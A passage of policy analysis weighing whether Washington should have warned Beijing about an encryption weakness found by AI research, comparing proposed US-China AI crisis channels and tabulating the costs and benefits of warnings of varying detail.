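Xiao's proposal comes closest to requiring a private warning, because it includes notification of AI vulnerabilities, though that could mean only flaws in AI systems and not flaws that AI finds in something else. The Center for American Progress' red phone is for raising urgent AI safety concerns in real time, which would probably cover the discovery. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two sides might contact each other between meetings about an "extraordinary or urgent development", which the discovery surely was.

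Sheehan would allow limited sharing of information about emerging threats if it served American interests, so his approach permits a warning without requiring it. For Kelly and colleagues and for Godek and Elmgren, whether to warn Beijing depends on what counts as a crisis or an incident, and in this case no agent had escaped and nobody had attacked anything. The Asia Society's approach doesn't settle whether to call, but it does show that it is unclear who would contact whom in Beijing, since Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue while the NSA handles the secret. A chips-for-safety deal would include a warning only if the negotiators had written one in.

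What a warning would have given away depends on how much it said:

| Content of the warning | Benefit to China | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Move to post-quantum encryption quickly** | An earlier start on replacing old systems | A hint that American laboratories have found something |
| **The names of the weak algorithms** | It can repair the most exposed systems first | Chinese researchers know where to look for an attack |
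| **The method of attack** | It can measure the danger exactly | China could use the method against anyone who has not switched |

The third kind of warning would have been reckless. Intelligence agencies store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so China might have used the method on American messages it had already collected. Replacing the encryption now would not protect those messages. Even the names would have helped China considerably, because a mathematician who knows that a problem has a solution, and where to look, is much more likely to find it. None of the proposals calls for sharing such details. The Center for American Progress wants open publication only for research on alignment and control, and Singer would keep dangerous specialist knowledge out of the talks.

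The general warning would have had much smaller drawbacks, and almost none once the NSA had published its own. It would have helped by reaching Chinese officials a few days earlier and letting them ask questions. Americans would have benefited somewhat too, since their companies and banks exchange data with Chinese ones, and criminals who discovered the same weaknesses could attack systems in either country.

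A call might also have calmed suspicions. The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. A Chinese official who saw it hurry to replace American encryption could easily conclude that it was already reading Chinese messages. The Americans could have denied this, but Beijing would have had no way to check, and the NSA might not have wanted to give that assurance. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying, and an intelligence agency would probably want to keep a weakness in a rival's encryption.

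Washington could also need a warning from Beijing one day. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and if DeepSeek found the next weakness, American officials would want to hear about it before criminals did. A short, general warning from Washington in December would have given them a precedent to cite. The published texts on the incident channel leave unclear whether it covers such discoveries, so either government could keep the next one to itself without breaking a commitment.
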